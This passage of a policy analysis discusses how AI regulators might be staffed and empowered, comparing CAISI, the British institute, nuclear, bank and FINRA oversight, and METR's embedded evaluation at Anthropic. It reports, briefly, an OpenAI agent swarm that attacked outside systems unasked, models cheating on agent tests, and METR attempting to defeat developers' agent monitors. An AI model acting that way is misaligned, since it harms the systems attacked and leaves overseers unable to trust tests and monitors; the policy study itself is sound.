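The British institute's record gives a rough check on the specialists' estimate. If 100 people had done nothing but test 30 models for two and a half years, each model would have taken about 100 person-months. The real figure must be lower, because the institute started with fewer people and does a lot of other research. Current practice is therefore near the bottom of the specialists' range or below it, as one would expect, since they were describing more thorough audits than anyone did in 2024.

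### What a staff count leaves out

#### Computing power

Without enough computing power, even excellent testers can spend their time waiting. IFP sets aside 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million budget. If one long attempt by an AI agent to break into a test network cost $500, that money would pay for about 11,400 attempts a year across all models and kinds of danger. This may be enough for routine tests, but a thorough search for rare failures could use up the money quickly.

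IFP also assumes that a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes, so the engineers who built it can move to other work. That looks optimistic, because a test becomes useless once every new model passes it, even if its questions stay secret. NIST researchers have also written about models that cheat on tests of AI agents. A regulator will probably have to keep most of its test builders.

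#### Access

What a team of ten testers can learn depends heavily on the access a developer gives them. Testers with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine and change its internal workings. Stein and colleagues thought that serious testing might require white-box access, along with entry to the company's facilities and security systems.

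CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for its access, whereas NRC inspectors have a legal right of entry. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Doubling CAISI's staff would not help much if a developer offered only the public version of its model.

#### Contractors and outside partners

CAISI's headcount understates its size, because outsiders do some of its work. It takes guest researchers and works with non-profit groups, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the company's first under a partnership with CAISI. The NRC, too, spends about two-fifths of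 its research money outside the agency.

Outside help can bring conflicts of interest, as it can with the NRC's laboratories. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. A regulator would also need its own specialists who can work on classified material. According to NIST, CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many researchers in a very international field.

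#### Legal powers

If Congress gave CAISI 2,300 staff but no new powers, developers could still release whatever models they liked. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers and a modest staff. A small testing body would probably gain more from added powers than from extra staff, because a developer that can lose permission to sell a model has a reason to do much of the testing itself and document it properly. The NRC relies on this incentive when it leaves the safety analysis to applicants.

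Congress has not moved far in this direction. One proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier developers to employ one, but the developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

#### Work that AI could do

AI tools could reduce the number of people needed. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. Another model can do a first reading in minutes. AI agents can also write test questions, run experiments overnight and try far more attacks than a four-person team in London could.

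The strongest argument against copying the NRC's headcount may be that its ratios come from an industry in which engineers read most documents themselves, while an AI regulator founded now would use AI models for much of that reading. The regulator would have to be careful about whose model it used, because that model may share the faults of the model under test. People would still need to check a sample of the results and take responsibility for the decision. Developers also build models faster with AI, so the regulator would use some of the time it saved to test more of them.

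### A release gate with a deadline

Some proposals would give the government a fixed time to test a model before release. The United States has a weak version of this. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

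If 25 of CAISI's 30 people dropped all other work, they could do 25 person-months of work in the 30 days allowed, but the lowest total from the specialists' estimates is 45 for one model. The British institute, with 100 people, could just manage two models at that level, but its whole technical staff would fall far short of the 425 person-months at the top of the range. A review as large as the NRC's for a new reactor, at 85,000 hours, would need almost 700 qualified people to finish in a month.

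Developers also tend to release models close together, since each wants to respond to its rivals' new models. A regulator staffed for the average month would be overwhelmed in a busy one. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping spare capacity or a list of approved outside experts whom the regulator could call in quickly. Both cost money even in quiet months, so a budget committee looking for savings might cut them.

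The law has to specify what happens if the regulator hasn't finished testing a model by the deadline. In American merger control, companies that have notified the government of a deal can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would go on sale with little or no testing if an understaffed regulator missed the deadline, so in practice the regulator could stop only the models it had time to examine.

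If the NRC misses a deadline, by contrast, the applicant still has no licence. A similar rule for AI would protect the public from an understaffed regulator, but it would delay models that may well be safe. It would also give developers a much stronger reason to seek more funding for the regulator, since a shortage of testers would hold up their own releases. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported.

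## Plans of 2026 to place examiners inside AI companies

A test just before release reveals little about how a company trained its model or what its own staff have been using it for. An embedded examiner, an outside assessor with a standing place and access inside the company, could look into both. Three 2026 proposals differ on who should do the checking. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that companies invite independent evaluators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November, calls for federal examiners. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry standards body.

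### Evaluators invited by the company

Amodei's plan followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

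In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work on these terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

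The fullest account of METR's terms of access to Anthropic is *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site that quotes the company's announcement. The METR team has Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

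These are generous terms for a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic chose the evaluators. It requires that they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. The second requirement could be strict or loose, depending on what counts as dependence. Accenture, for example, sells consulting services built around Anthropic's models, but it is a very large firm with many other sources of income.

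Anthropic has proposed a stricter rule for the industry than the one it follows. Its legislative framework, as The Decoder describes it, would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator.

The evaluators also have no power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, though they can publish a warning. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but no law requires Anthropic to maintain it. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September doesn't change this. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

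In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of five elements he thinks federal AI legislation should contain, and he does not present the voluntary version as sufficient.

### Federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes federal examiners, which would take the choice of examiner away from the company. The proposal draws on both bank and nuclear oversight.

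Bank and nuclear regulators use examiners in much the same way. A government agency hires the examiners and decides where they work, and the industry pays for them through compulsory charges. The law entitles examiners to see the company's records and question its staff, and the agency can order the company to change its practices. A version for AI companies that kept these features would remove the main weaknesses of Anthropic's arrangement.

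But the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, while American bank regulators keep their examination reports and ratings confidential. Even the bank normally may not disclose its own rating. One reason is that news of a weakness could cause depositors to withdraw their money and ruin a bank that might have recovered.

An AI company has no depositors, so the nuclear practice is probably the better one to copy. Some findings would have to stay private because they would help attackers or competitors. The NRC withholds particular documents or passages that contain similar material, and it decides for itself whether a company's request for secrecy is justified.

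Federal examiners would also depend on the government that employed them. Reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing test results suggest that the government might keep examiners from publishing an inconvenient finding, even if they were independent of the developer.

### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation, but federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join it. Its members' fees pay for most of its work. FINRA writes rules, hires examiners, and can demand records and testimony from members. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. It publishes its disciplinary decisions but not its routine examination reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal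 agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

An AI body built this way could pay more than the civil service, but it would need a law to give it real power over its members. A developer facing expulsion from a voluntary body could leave and keep selling its models. Congress is also limited in how much power it can give a private organisation. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

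The small number of frontier developers further weakens the comparison with FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily dominate it. If five frontier developers formed a similar body, three of them could outvote the others and write rules that their smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Competition law might prevent such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

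Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure encourages companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection to self-policing applies more strongly to Hassabis's industry body than to letting METR into Anthropic, because the industry body would set the rules as well as check compliance. Strong federal supervision could address part of the objection, but Congress would then have to create much of the public regulator that an industry body might seem to make unnecessary.

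### How the plans compare with a resident inspector

The table compares a resident inspector with the METR team and with the existing examiners that the other two plans draw on. An AI law could depart from either model.

| | NRC resident | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiner | FINRA examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The NRC | Anthropic | A government agency | FINRA |
| Who pays | The NRC, mostly from compulsory fees | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | The agency, mostly from charges on banks | FINRA, mostly from members' fees |
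| Access | A legal right | By agreement | A legal right | A condition of compulsory membership |
| What the public sees | Most findings | METR's assessments, after redaction | Formal orders, but not examination reports | Disciplinary decisions |
| Power to stop the company | The NRC can suspend the licence | None | The agency can order a bank to end a practice | FINRA can suspend or expel the firm |

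METR's day-to-day access is quite close to an NRC resident's. Both have an office on the premises, can look things up without asking a manager to fetch them, and can talk to staff. METR has more freedom to report its findings, since it writes and publishes under its own name, while a resident's findings go through the NRC. METR can also examine the company's plans and forecasts, whereas a resident mainly checks whether the plant complies with its licence.

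METR is in a much weaker position in a dispute, because Anthropic could end METR's access and METR would have no legal remedy. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check because of this weakness, its small staff and its close ties to the industry.

That conclusion is slightly overstated, because Anthropic invited METR in publicly and would look bad if it removed the evaluators after a critical report. But embarrassment deters a company least when a report threatens something worth more than its reputation, such as the release of a new model.

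### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of what outsiders can learn this way is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

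This adds up to about six months of one person's work. Stein and colleagues collected specialists' estimates for auditing a single model, and the lowest was 45 months. METR was answering a narrower question, but the comparison shows roughly how small the effort was.

#### An estimate of the speed-up

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

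The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. These explanations have different implications, so the figure of two is best treated as a rough central estimate.

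METR also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. For example, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

#### A more careful reading of Anthropic's own report

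METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

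Anthropic's public statement expressed more certainty than the company had, though the statement was not false. An outsider could hardly have found this out without reading the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous risk report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

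#### What Anthropic removed

Readers could see METR's conclusions but much less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

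Anthropic argued, reasonably, that if the evidence showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But a company could use the same argument to withhold almost anything commercially valuable, and Anthropic applied it to its own case. METR added that much of the unpublished evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently had they seen it.

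A government body could have helped by reading the unredacted version and reporting whether the conclusions followed. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute would be the obvious choices, but each would need its own agreement with Anthropic.

#### Not a product of the September commitment

The assessment started a month before Amodei made his promise, though it looks like the promise's first result. Its terms were also different, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information instead of only a few agreed categories. The two arrangements overlapped in October, and some of the same METR employees may have worked under both. The difference in team size doesn't rule this out, since six people could easily amount to two and a half full-time posts.

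The assessment is therefore good evidence of what METR can learn with deep access, but not of how the September commitment will work. That will become clearer when METR publishes something based mainly on the new access. Internal figures on staff numbers or AI use do not obviously fit any of the redaction categories Anthropic gave as examples, so if Anthropic removes such figures again, the categories are broader than they sound.

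### Whether an examiner needs a desk

Michael Bennett thinks people who want resident inspectors for AI give too much weight to where the inspectors work. His argument builds on Peter Wills's 2025 case for supervising AI developers the way governments supervise banks.

Supervision in this sense requires that examiners can demand information beyond the standard reports and decide what to pursue and how to respond. Wills would let a supervisor forbid, delay or reverse a model's release, or order changes to it. Bennett argues that information should arrive continuously, through regular reports, automatic data feeds, meetings and unscheduled questions. He also wants a dedicated team to follow each company long enough to understand its technology, managers and habits. Once those conditions are in place, he regards a permanent desk at the company as a practical detail.

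He finds banks a closer comparison than reactors. Most of a bank's work consists of records and decisions that an examiner can study remotely, and a bank's condition can worsen quickly between scheduled inspections. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest American banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

Bennett argues that AI companies resemble banks in these respects. Some of the most serious risks may arise before release, when a company uses a new model to help build the next one. A regulator that only tested finished products would miss that period. The small number of frontier developers also makes close supervision affordable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. At that rate, five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people.

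#### What the nuclear record suggests

The NRC's history partly supports Bennett. Travel and preparation used up much of its visiting inspectors' time, but an examiner with an account on a company's internal systems does not have to travel. Much of the work worth watching in an AI company also happens on those systems, in code, training records and staff messages. Standing permission to search those systems is the closest equivalent to walking around a plant without an escort.

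METR's experience supports the same conclusion. It made its discovery about the August risk report by reading a private document, which it could have read anywhere. Dedicated attention also explains some of what people value in resident inspectors. They needed a couple of years at one plant, as well as an office there, before they saw patterns in its faults.

Still, people tell a familiar colleague things they would not put in writing, especially if their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. An engineer who is uneasy about a training run may mention it over lunch to an examiner she knows, but is less likely to arrange a video call with a regulator. The effect is hard to measure, and 15 interviews in 11 weeks do not suggest that METR relied heavily on casual conversation. Such conversation may matter more once the evaluators have been there for a year.

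#### Protecting the model's weights

The case for placing examiners inside a company is stronger when they need access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the finished model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so each outside organisation that holds a copy gives thieves another target, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to be as well defended as a large developer.

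METR (2026) describes two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

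Examiners who study the weights should therefore do so on the developer's premises and machines, as Bennett accepts. This protects the model, but a company that issues an examiner's laptop may be able to see what the examiner reads. Just as NRC rules bar plant staff from announcing an inspector's presence, an AI law could bar managers from looking at examiners' searches while letting the security team check for theft.

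The best arrangement is probably for examiners to do most of their reading remotely and keep a desk at the company for interviews and work on the model weights. They should also have the right to arrive unannounced, so that the company cannot use remote work to keep them out of the building.

#### Where banks are a poor guide

Continuous supervision by a dedicated team has not always worked for banks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they identified. Unlike the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who failed to understand what they saw, the bank's supervisors understood a good deal of what was wrong but were slow to use their powers.

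Bank supervisors also have agreed measures to support their judgments, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses, while AI examiners have nothing as widely accepted. Bennett thinks this makes flexible supervision more suitable than fixed rules, since nobody yet knows what the rules should be. He may be right about the early years, but examiners would find it difficult to use their discretion against a company that disagrees. If an examiner says that a training run is too dangerous and the company's experts say it is not, a judge or minister would have little basis for choosing between them. A few fixed limits would give the examiner a firmer basis for decisions.

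### Capture in a very small labour market

AI examiners and the people they examine often belong to the same professional circle. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw, and Gyges suspects METR would have trouble meeting the same standard.

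METR's reviews so far show no sign of capture. It rejected the reasoning of one Anthropic report and thought another had understated the company's progress. But neither review forced Anthropic to give up anything valuable. METR's independence would be tested more if it found a profitable model too dangerous to release, especially if it had come to depend on access from Anthropic for much of its research. METR also acknowledges that several AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, and it could not easily replace either.

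Government examiners can come under similar pressure. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly made while assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts rejected her lawsuit. On the recordings, supervisors discussed how hard to press the bank, and many listeners found them too deferential.

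#### Rotation

Moving examiners regularly prevents them from becoming too attached to one company. The NRC allows a resident inspector to stay at a plant for seven years, which would be far too long at a company that changes its leading model several times a year. Two or three years might be enough, particularly if examiners left at different times so that the team kept some knowledge of the company.

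With only five developers, an examiner who moved would usually go to a direct competitor of the last company, and developers would worry that the examiner would take their secrets along. Bank examiners face the same difficulty, and federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose what they learn from examinations without permission. An AI law could make the same kind of disclosure a crime for AI examiners.

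Rotation would do less about friendships, though, because an examiner transferred from Anthropic to OpenAI might well have former classmates and flatmates at both. Disclosure and case-by-case exclusion would be more useful, as they are for resident inspectors who have relatives at a plant.

#### Cooling-off periods

An examiner who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. Since 2004, federal law has required senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving the government before taking a job with a bank they had recently overseen.

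A bank examiner who is temporarily barred from joining a bank she examined can still work for thousands of other institutions. If an AI examiner could not join the developer she had examined, four comparable employers would remain. That limit seems tolerable, but it would do little about her wish to please the industry in general. If the ban covered all frontier developers, she would have to leave her specialism for a year, in a field where skills go out of date quickly. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. The regulator could reduce the burden by paying her salary during that year, perhaps in return for training new examiners.

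The same problem arises when developers' employees become examiners. Forbidding them to own shares, as Anthropic already does for its evaluators, addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. They may still expect to return to their old employer, and a regulator that needed their expertise could not turn all of them away. It could at least keep them from examining that company.

#### Comparing companies

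Bank supervisors sometimes send one team to study the same subject at several banks. The comparison may reveal that the examiners assigned to one bank have gradually come to accept poor practices. It can also show that a practice everyone at one company considers normal is unusual. The NRC did something similar when cracks at Oconee prompted it to ask other plants about their nozzles.

This may be the most useful remedy for AI because it doesn't rely on keeping examiners and engineers apart socially, but it requires access to more than one developer. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. It is therefore better placed than an evaluator that knows only one company, although it cannot compel any of the five to take part again.

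Five companies are a small sample, and they could all share the same bad practices because they hire from one another and tend to use similar methods. An examiner could therefore report that a company's safeguards were normal for the industry when the whole industry's safeguards were inadequate. Repeatable tests would give some protection, because a second team could check the result against a fixed standard as well as against competitors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.
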